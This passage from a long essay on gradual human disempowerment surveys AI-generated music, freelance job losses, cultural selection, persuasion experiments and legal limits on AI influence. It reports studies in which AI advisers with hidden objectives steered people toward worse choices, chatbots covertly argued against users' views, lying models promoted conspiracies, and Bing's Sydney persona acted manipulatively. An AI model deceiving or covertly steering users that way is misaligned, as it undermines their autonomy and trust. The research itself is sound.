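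All of this depends on software that recognises AI music. Deezer's detector looks for signatures that generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the sound. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports the company's claim that it filters out 99.9% of AI music. That figure doesn't cover human songs wrongly flagged as AI. Deezer receives about 90,000 human tracks on a peak day, so a 1% error rate would mislabel 900 of them. The detectors also count only tracks that AI made entirely. A song may still count as human if the singer took the chords, lyrics and backing vocals from AI, so AI's share of creative decisions could be much larger than its share of listening.

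Web articles show a similar gap between production and attention. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the search-marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles. By November 2024, the detector classed about half of new articles as AI-written, and the share then levelled off. In tests, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite generated with AI, so the true share was probably nearer 48%. The sample came from Common Crawl, a public archive that many newspapers block, so AI's share of all new articles may be lower still. In a companion study, Graphite found that people wrote 86% of the articles ranking in Google Search.

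The figures for books and video are much narrower. Originality.ai, which sells a detector, flagged 82% of 558 herbal-remedy books that appeared on Amazon in the first nine months of 2025, but quick self-published guides are not typical of books. The video-software firm Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in 2025 and judged that 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown were AI-generated. That count measures what YouTube showed a new user, not the share of uploads made with AI. It suggests that AI-generated media can get far more attention where a recommendation system doesn't limit its reach. Images are even harder to count, because most never enter a catalogue.

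### Dividing the royalties

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay musicians from a common pool. Under this pro rata model, an artist whose songs get 1% of all streams receives 1% of the money (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026).

Suppose the pool is $100 million a month and people play human songs 10 billion times, so each play earns one cent. A singer with a million plays receives $10,000. The table shows how AI songs would change her income. The numbers are invented, except for the 85%, which is Deezer's upper figure for fraud.

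| | Plays that earn money | Singer's plays | Singer's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI songs | 10 billion | 1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Bots add 200 million plays of AI songs | 10.2 billion | 1,000,000 | $9,804 |
| The service refuses to pay for 85% of those | 10.03 billion | 1,000,000 | $9,970 |
| Instead, people move 30% of their listening to AI | 10 billion | 700,000 | $7,000 |
| The same, but AI songs earn nothing | 7 billion | 700,000 | $10,000 |

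Uploads alone don't reduce the singer's income, because a song with no plays takes no money from the pool. So AI probably takes a very small share of royalties at present. In the last row, the singer earns as much as she did before AI, even though she has lost 30% of her audience.

CISAC, an international body of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy estimate that AI puts nearly 25% of creators' revenue at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion. If the whole loss came from AI songs taking a share of streaming royalties, those songs would need about a quarter of all paid plays, more than fifty times their current share of listening on Apple Music. But creators can also lose money in other ways.

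### Commissions and beginners

Many illustrators, writers and composers live on commissions, not royalties. Suppose a café chain used to pay an illustrator $800 for the drawings on its menu, and an image generator can now make forty versions for a few dollars. At that price, sellers put many more pictures online, and the illustrator's portfolio becomes harder to find. She cuts her price or loses the job. Beginners also learn through paid work on menus, logos and birthday songs. If that work disappears, there may be fewer experienced illustrators ten years later.

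The best evidence on the early steps comes from freelance websites. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, 2024) compares Upwork freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected, such as copywriting, with those in less affected ones, before and after ChatGPT's release. Affected freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. After image generators such as Midjourney appeared, freelancers in design and image editing got about 4% fewer jobs and earned about 9% less.

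*Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, found larger effects by counting the jobs clients advertised. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing, programming and similar work had fallen 21% relative to posts for work that AI could not easily do. Posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators arrived. The difference may be because established freelancers kept some clients while fewer new jobs appeared, which would hurt newcomers most.

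But Hui and colleagues found that a good record did not protect freelancers, and that the most successful may have lost more than others. This is some evidence against the idea that AI takes beginners' work first. Both studies looked at small online jobs, which are only one part of creative work, and at the models of 2022 and 2023, which were far weaker than today's. Neither could show how people's skills change over a decade.

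The later steps may begin before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect that once a job looks likely to be automated, people will stop training for it and firms will stop paying for their training. A teenager who expects AI to write all film music by 2035 has little reason to spend ten years learning orchestration. If enough people decide not to learn it, film studios will need AI whether or not it writes better music than people do.

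Cheap tools also let more people create. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied an online marketplace for stock images that had begun accepting AI-generated ones. Buyers benefited from more choice, while artists who did not use AI were crowded out. Some of the new sellers may have had ideas for pictures they couldn't draw. A person who can't play the guitar can now make a song about their street, and if they care how it comes out, AI lets them make creative decisions they couldn't make before.

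### A culture that doesn't need hosts

Kulveit and colleagues worry more about which ideas survive than about artists' incomes. Cultural selection is the process by which some ideas, styles and practices spread and others die out. Until now, all of these have needed people to adopt them and pass them on, which has favoured human welfare in two ways. First, useful practices, such as a good recipe or a way of settling quarrels, helped the people who adopted them, and those people passed them on. Second, although harmful practices could also spread by exploiting fear or forcing people to take part, those that badly damaged their community tended to vanish when it lost out to other communities.

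For example, the Shakers, an American religious group, practised celibacy and so depended on converts and adopted children. They have dwindled from several thousand members to a handful. Celibacy did them no great harm, but it limited how far their way of life could spread. An AI could write Shaker hymns and argue for Shaker beliefs online even if no Shakers were left. It could also keep recruiting people to an ideology that urged them to harm themselves, even after the ideology had lost every follower.

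This limit has never worked very well, since people have carried some terrible ideas for centuries, and AI would weaken it further in several ways. If AI makes the songs and essays, chooses which ones to pass on and forms part of the audience, selection will partly favour whatever is easy for AI systems to understand and repeat. AI could also speed up selection. A human preacher might try a few versions of a sermon in a year, while an AI could test thousands in an afternoon and keep the ones that people can't stop watching. Societies would have less time to learn which of them do damage.

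Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, as an early example of culture that spreads partly because machines reproduce it so easily. Sydney was moody, defensive about its identity and sometimes manipulative. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, will now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

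The example is only weak evidence for their argument. Nobody at Meta set out to build Sydney into Llama, but Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so people did most of the selecting. People have also acted against it, and companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent such behaviour.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on text from an earlier version of itself, and repeated this for several generations. The models first lost rare words and facts and eventually produced nonsense, such as a text that began with medieval church towers and ended as a list of jackrabbits. But *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found that the models did not collapse if the researchers added each generation's text to the original human data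 instead of replacing that data.

The second set-up is closer to what developers do, because they keep their old data and filter the new. A general collapse therefore seems unlikely. The first result may still matter for culture, since the rare material that disappears earliest could include dialects, minority traditions and odd personal styles. Developers can choose to protect this material, but then a few companies decide, through their filters, which parts of human culture the next models learn well.

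### Do people steer culture by paying for it?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, accepts that culture has so far stayed within limits that kept people economically productive, and that AI could remove those limits. But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argues that people could still steer culture as buyers. Even if AI produces nearly everything, humans will decide what sells if they have much more money than AIs. He argues that an ideology in favor of human extinction would lose customers, because people have strong instincts against dying. He also expects that some people will visibly do badly because addictive media exploit them, and that the next generation will learn from this and copy those who do well.

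The music figures give him some support. AI supplies up to half of new songs, but people mostly listen to music made by humans. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 45% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, and Deezer then announced a switch that hides it from search results. The services would probably have promoted AI music if listeners had wanted more of it, and this responsiveness to listeners is human influence in the sense used here.

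But buyers mostly choose from what a recommendation system puts in front of them. Streaming services currently hold AI music back, and they could stop doing so. Spotify plans to launch its own paid tool for AI covers and remixes in early 2027, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). That tool openly offers people something they may want. A service could also make a less visible change, by filling its quiet piano playlists with AI tracks it owned so that it could keep the royalties. Someone listening while they work might never notice, even if they would have cancelled their subscription had they known.

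Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. Suppose an AI tells a child bedtime stories in which she is always the hero. At fifteen, she finds novels about strangers dull and pays for more stories about herself. By the working definition, she has plenty of influence, because she gets what she wants and could have something else if she wanted it. But the company behind the stories helped to form her taste and now profits from it. Parents, schools and publishers have always shaped children's tastes too, though none of them could write each child a new book every night and measure how long she stayed awake.

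Davidson's point about copying people who do well should apply best when harm is quick and easy to see. People soon abandon a diet that makes them ill, but it might take twenty years to learn whether constant personalised stories make people lonely, and by then the stories would have changed many times.

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, companies sell AIs that are slightly addictive and flatter their users. Most people prefer AIs that play down the long-term costs, and they take warnings from anyone else as an attack on their status. More careful people use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. People continue to shape culture through what they buy, but their choices lead to a future in which they control less and less.

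AI audiences are another problem for the reply. Bots already play AI songs on Deezer, but that is fraud, so a law-abiding AI wouldn't do it. It could lawfully act as a personal agent that reads hotel reviews and books a room. The hotel then has more reason to write for the agent than for the guest. The guest's spending still influences what the hotel writes if the agent knows what the guest likes. But if millions of agents share a habit of their own, such as preferring long descriptions, they could change how hotels write without any guest wanting it.

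Davidson's reply also depends on people having most of the money. If AIs earned wages and owned property, as Guive Assadi proposes, an AI could pay for essays that no person would read. Even if humans keep all the wealth, each person's influence on demand depends on how much they can spend. If a few owners hold most of the wealth, they will have far more influence than everyone else over anything expensive to make, such as films.

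### Labels, filters and bans

Streaming services have adopted different policies on AI music. Deezer labels the AI music it detects. Spotify marks invented artists as an "AI Persona" and keeps them out of its recommendations, but still pays royalties when real people play their songs. Apple Music is introducing a "Made With AI" label for tracks in which AI created a material part. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that the companies supplying the music must declare this. Bandcamp, where fans buy directly from musicians, banned AI songs in January 2026. Tidal announced in November that from 9 December it would reject and remove every wholly AI-generated track, deleting about 29 million songs.

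Labels on AI music are unreliable so far. In December 2026, The Guardian reported on a leaked study by one of the three major record companies, which compete with AI music and so have an interest in the result. The study found that all the main services carried unlabeled AI tracks with millions of plays. Houghton (2026) reports in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* that a song by the AI act Sienna Rose could be labeled on one service but not on another. Self-declaration is weak because people who admit to using AI may lose plays. Automatic detection is stronger, but uploaders already use tools that remove traces of AI from recordings.

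Strict rules make mistakes more harmful. If one in a thousand of the songs Tidal deletes were made by humans, 29,000 human songs would disappear. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that Deezer also plans to remove tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months. If the rule on unplayed tracks applied to all music, it would remove some human songs before anyone had found them.

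Labels probably help buyers more than any other measure, because people who prefer human music can't choose it without knowing which songs humans made. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 80% of people wanted labels on both AI-generated and AI-assisted music. AI-assisted music is much harder to label usefully, because almost every song may soon involve some AI, and listeners would learn nothing from a label that appears on every song. Apple tries to set a threshold with the phrase "material part", but someone has to decide whether an AI bass line meets it.

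### Who owns a song that nobody wrote?

Copyright gives human creators a different kind of protection. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. In March 2025 a US federal appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, holding that an author must be human. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that writing a prompt does not normally give a person enough control to count as the author of the result. People can still own the parts they write, edit or arrange themselves.

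If AI makes a song with no real human contribution, anyone in the United States may copy it. This rule matters a great deal to a film studio, which earns money for decades by stopping others from using its characters. The studio has a reason to keep human writers and designers, at least for the parts it most wants to own. The rule matters much less to someone who uploads 10,000 background tracks, because that business depends on plays, and hardly anyone would bother to copy the tracks. Uploaders also don't have to prove to a streaming service that a person wrote their songs.

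Other countries may grant copyright more readily than the United States. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image because the user had made enough choices through prompts and settings. Even the American rule requires only some human creativity, so people need not make most of the decisions. A songwriter who asked AI for fifty melodies, picked one and rewrote the chorus could own the copyright in the new chorus, though few listeners would know which part the songwriter had written.

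## Do AI systems change what people think and say?

People influence laws and culture by acting on what they want, and other people have always helped shape those wants. AI now shapes them too, in three ways. A chatbot can argue openly for a position. It can also steer people who came to it for something else, such as help with an essay or a quick answer about the news. And if millions of people consult the same few models, their language and ideas may grow more alike even though nobody is trying to persuade them.

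### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI now changes minds more effectively than expert human persuaders in text conversations. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. In the first, the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something non-political instead.

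The researchers gave the human debaters a good chance to win. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

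| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner made inaccurate claims.

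In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser from a fundraising firm raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI with campaign advertising. They tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments on two American issues. A chatbot raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved people by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a human video. The researchers adapted that estimate from an earlier study, adjusting for differences between the samples, because a technical fault had left their own video blank.

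This comparison is rather generous to AI, since the videos lasted under a minute and the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words, but it resembles the choice a campaign might face between buying adverts and running a chatbot. The results also suggest that giving people more information does not always persuade them more. Telling the models to persuade with information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's models less so, and conversations with more sources and numbers did not change people's minds any more than others.

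### Getting anyone to listen

These effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

The participants had also agreed to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

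This result doesn't show that hidden arguments are weaker than open ones, because the groups differed in how much persuasion they received as well as in whether they knew about it. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may go weeks without mentioning economic policy, while the people in the open conversation talked about little else. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure directly and found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested, by an estimated two points or more, whereas a label had little effect. So a given argument probably works better when its purpose is hidden, but a hidden persuader has to find occasions to make it.

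That is still reassuring for anyone who fears that chatbots are quietly changing their users' minds on big political questions. Among 100 million users, a shift of one percentage point would mean a million people giving a different answer. But to cause it, a company would have to deliberately bias its chatbot for months without a leak, while users also heard from newspapers, friends and rival chatbots.

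Open persuaders struggle to get attention too. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 midterms that used chatbots to text voters, of whom only 1.7% replied. At that rate, texting 100,000 people would have changed about 360 people's answers if every reply had led to a conversation as effective as the open one in the eight-week experiment. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect elections and adverts work differently from conversations. Linch agrees in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that AI probably doesn't yet beat professionals outside the laboratory, but stresses how little anyone knows about this.

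### Steering people who asked for help

An AI system already has the attention of people who bring it a task. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, a 2023 paper by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people each wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and favoured one side. These participants were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote alone, and more likely to say they agreed with it in a survey afterwards. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people, and warning participants about the bias didn't reduce them.

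Those assistants only finished sentences, but newer agents do whole analyses, which involve many small choices with no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether a policy should continue. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then argued honestly for that option.

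The specialists chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

By the working definition, these specialists had little influence over the analysis, because most of the choices followed the coin. In a single analysis, they probably lost nothing by deferring, since both options were reasonable and they may not have cared which one they used. But if thousands of analysts use a model with the same leaning, a whole field could shift toward one option without any of them having chosen that shift.

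That experiment used an honest agent. In September 2026, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published one in which some AI advisers had a hidden objective to promote a bad option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that 233 people consulted the advisers about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. The biased advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. In every version, at least three-quarters of people called the biased adviser helpful.

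Hidden influence worked much better here than in the eight-week experiment, most likely because these people had asked for advice on the decision the adviser wanted to change. Few people have firm views about fitness trackers, while many have held views about economic policy for years. Hidden influence may therefore matter more for purchases, medical choices and technical decisions at work than for the political opinions that most of the research has tested.

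People can learn to distrust an AI that gives bad advice, but only if they find out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI. An assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 21% of the time if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time, and an assistant that was always right did no better. A voter who takes bad advice about a tax reform may never find out that it was wrong, since such advice is harder to check than the answer to a physics puzzle.

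AI can also change people's behavior without changing their beliefs. In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil surveyed about 4,000 Americans for *What Would Jeeves Do?* (2026) and let some of them talk to an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. The AI generally advised them to spend less. The advice changed how people's expectations affected their spending, but their understanding of inflation stayed about the same.

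### Answers instead of articles

Search engines now often answer questions themselves, where they used to send people to pages that someone else had written. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Some of the gap may arise because AI summaries appear more often for questions with one-sentence answers. The study also covered searches of every kind, not only those for news.

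Similarweb, a web analytics firm, estimates that the share of news searches that ended without a click to a news site rose from 56% in May 2024 to 69% in May 2025. ChatGPT sent about 25 million visits to news publishers in the first five months of 2025, far more than a year earlier. But monthly visits from search had fallen by roughly 600 million since a peak in mid-2024, so the visits from ChatGPT replaced only a small part of those lost. An American election helped produce that peak, so AI can't explain the whole decline.

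Readers can compare one editor's choice of front-page stories with a rival's, but a chatbot picks facts separately for each person who asks, so nobody sees what it told everyone else. It can also get them wrong. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, most often with the sources. The models have improved a lot since then, but better answers could further reduce visits to news sites. If those sites employ fewer reporters as a result, chatbots will have less to summarise, particularly about small places where only one reporter attended council meetings.

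Still, people who ask AI about politics do seem to learn from it. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. In their randomised trials with 2,858 people, talking to a chatbot made participants more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by about as much as searching the internet themselves did. This held when the researchers varied the models and their instructions.

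### Sounding alike

A few companies make the models that most people consult, and even rival models give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver.

People have adopted some of the models' word choices. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated, from sudden increases in the use of words such as "delves", that AI had helped to write at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found a similar change in speech across about 360,000 academic talks and 770,000 podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, speakers made more use of words it favours, including "delve", "meticulous" and "boast". Some speakers may have been reading AI-written scripts, though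 this is less likely in casual podcasts.

Vocabulary is poor evidence about beliefs. A biologist can start saying "meticulous" without changing their mind about anything. People often pick up words from films and colleagues, and they can also drop them. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after people began to mock it in early 2024, while less conspicuous words typical of AI text, such as "significant", continued to spread.

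Experiments on how AI affects people's ideas are more relevant to public debate. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some could see up to five AI-generated ideas, and readers rated their stories about 8% more novel than those written without AI. But the AI-assisted stories were also about 10% more similar to one another. Writers therefore had a good reason to use AI even though it left readers with a less varied collection.

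The loss may be greater for some people than for others. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as their favourite food and festivals. With AI suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more American in style. The assistant tended to suggest pizza and Christmas, and the Indians had to correct it more often than the Americans did to say what they meant.

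In other experiments, AI did not always make people's work more alike. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people a mixture of human and AI ideas before they came up with their own, and passed each person's idea on to later participants. In groups that saw many AI ideas, people's ideas became more diverse but no better. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays became more alike when people wrote with a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, but not when they used the original. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people who rely on AI for years think more alike even when they aren't using it.

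The only large test of AI's effect on opinions shows little sign of convergence so far. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), Americans discussed policy proposals with six models from different companies. The models moved average opinion in very similar ways, but participants' views ended up slightly more spread out than before.

### Is a good argument a loss of influence?

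The working definition of human influence doesn't settle whether people lose influence when something changes what they want. Suppose a shopkeeper opposes a bus lane because she expects to lose customers. An AI shows her that sales rose on four similar streets, she checks the figures, and she changes her mind. She still wants customers, and her vote now does more to bring them in. It would be odd to say she had lost influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around that process by deceiving them.

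Suppose instead that the bus company pays for the AI, which picks the 37 most favourable facts from a pile of 200. A parking firm's AI could have picked another 37 and kept her opposed. Every fact is true and she can inspect them all, yet her vote depends on which firm reached her. A useful test is whether reversing the AI's instructions would have put her on the other side. If so, her vote depends more on those instructions than on anything she cares about. If both firms reach her, she is in a much better position, roughly that of a juror who has heard both sides.

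Current models often fail this test. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues told chatbots to argue against whatever each participant already thought, and the chatbots shifted the views of both supporters and opponents. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory substantially as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted the theory.

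In the same experiments, debunking conspiracy theories produced more of the very large changes of mind than promoting them did, and a later correction could undo the effects of promotion. Telling a model to say only accurate things made it far worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as an AI that was trying to persuade. The effect was much weaker without the evidence and reasoned arguments, so people seem to have changed their minds for good reasons in these cases.

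Most people who talk to a chatbot about politics use one that hasn't been told to take a side, but it may still influence them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that voice conversations shifted opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade. Judging whether such influence is benign requires a standard that doesn't assume which opinions are correct. Hewitt and colleagues take theirs from deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions competing experts and discusses the issues in small groups. Organisers survey the participants' opinions before and after.

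Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting and chatbots themselves. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and asked three-quarters of them to discuss some of the proposals with one of the six models. The rest chatted about travel. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the AI conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. The travel group's opinions showed no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot or thinking about the questions again doesn't explain the result.

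This is some of the best evidence that AI's ordinary influence on opinion can be good. Anyone can talk to a chatbot for ten minutes, whereas a deliberative poll takes a lot of organising. But similar shifts in opinion don't prove that people reasoned similarly. Deliberative polls aren't perfectly neutral either, since somebody has to choose the briefings and experts. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge both points, and add that a model might sometimes improve on a poll by giving people information the organisers left out.

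The result also applies only to those six models as their companies had set them up in 2025. A developer could make a model favor one side on a single issue without changing how it handles the other 64. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain power just by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. That would concentrate power, and the people whose minds changed might feel they had learned a lot.

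Conversations with chatbots also differ from deliberative polls because they don't include other citizens. A Republican at a deliberative poll has to explain a position on carbon emissions to a Democrat who thinks it is wrong, and listen to the reply. In the original polls on American political issues, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but it stayed about the same after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models agreed with their users too readily, though they didn't test this.

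## How much does obeying the law limit this influence?

An AI system that obeyed the law would have to give up some very effective ways of influencing people and governments. It couldn't bribe a senator, forge a constituent's letter or intimidate a judge. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that would do such things for its principal whenever it expected to get away with them. Ruling out henchmen would give people substantial protection, because a henchman could be a better criminal than a person. It wouldn't betray its principal for a lighter sentence, and the principal might be able to erase its memory.

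But close to each of these crimes there is usually something similar that the law allows. The table gives examples from the United States.

| Generally illegal | Generally legal |
|---|---|
| Paying a senator to vote a certain way | Spending any amount on independent adverts for a senator who already votes that way |
| Sending an agency letters in the names of people who never agreed | Finding 20,000 people who agree to send a letter that AI wrote |
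| Secretly lobbying for a foreign government | Doing the same work after registering as a foreign agent |
| Publishing a damaging falsehood about a person | Publishing a falsehood about what a bill would do |
| Lying to investors to get their money | Telling voters only the facts that favour one side |

Some of the prohibitions are also narrower than they sound. Governor Bob McDonnell of Virginia and his wife accepted more than $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman who wanted the state's universities to study his product. In 2016 the Supreme Court overturned McDonnell's conviction, holding that arranging a meeting is not by itself an "official act" under the federal bribery law. Lying to a federal agency about something that matters to its decision is a crime, but the same statute mostly doesn't cover what lobbyists tell members of Congress. In 2012 the Court struck down a law against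 lying about military medals, because false statements do not lose constitutional protection just by being false.

Obeying the law leaves a lot of this influence untouched for four reasons. Courts mostly judge acts one at a time, constitutions protect political speech, many rules are based on the assumption that human work is expensive, and those who must obey a law can help rewrite it.

### Lawful acts can add up

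In the farmland example, every sale is valid, so no judge ever has to decide whether the region should stop growing food. Similarly, US companies must notify the government in advance only of large acquisitions, in 2026 generally those worth more than $133.9 million. If a company run largely by AI agents bought 200 local news sites from separate owners for $2 million each, it would spend $400 million without having to report any of the purchases. The law does sometimes consider a series of acts together. In 2023, antitrust officials sued over a string of purchases of anaesthesia practices in Texas, and they could challenge the news site purchases in the same way. But they would have to show harm to competition, for instance that advertisers now pay more, and it wouldn't be enough to show that 200 towns now get their news from one owner's AI.

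Political influence has no equivalent of antitrust law. Anyone who can legally draft one amendment can normally draft 10,000, and no regulator is responsible for deciding when one party has written too much of the law.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, makes the stronger claim that AI's power is moving beyond the distinction between legal and illegal altogether. Companies begin with lawful or arguably lawful investments, such as collecting text from the internet to train a model. Courts can decide whether that infringed copyright. But Veitch thinks they cannot apply legal categories to what the trained system later does by itself, because it isn't a legal person and sanctions don't motivate it. The claim seems too strong for lobbying or litigation. A court could easily classify sending a senator an AI-written amendment as legal, but that classification, though correct for every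 amendment, would not account for their combined effect.

### The right to lobby

In the 1950s, eastern US railroads hired a public relations firm to turn people against long-distance lorries. The firm produced material that seemed to come from independent citizens and civic groups. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill that would have let lorries carry heavier loads, and the truckers sued under antitrust law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled for the railroads. The justices disapproved of the deception, but held that antitrust law does not cover campaigns to influence legislation, even when the aim is to destroy a competitor.

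Lawyers call this Noerr-Pennington immunity, after that case and one from 1965. The Court later extended it to petitions to agencies and courts. The main exception is for shams, where someone uses the process itself to hurt a rival and doesn't care about the result. Since 1993, a lawsuit has counted as a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect to win it. AI can find a respectable argument for almost any claim, which may make this exception harder to use.

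The First Amendment also protects spending on political speech. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court held that the government may not limit what corporations spend on independent political adverts, because political speech does not lose protection just because the speaker is a corporation. A company that has AI write its adverts has the same right as one that hires a copywriter. But eight of the nine justices also upheld rules requiring advertisers to disclose who is paying, so legislators have more room to demand disclosure than to limit spending.

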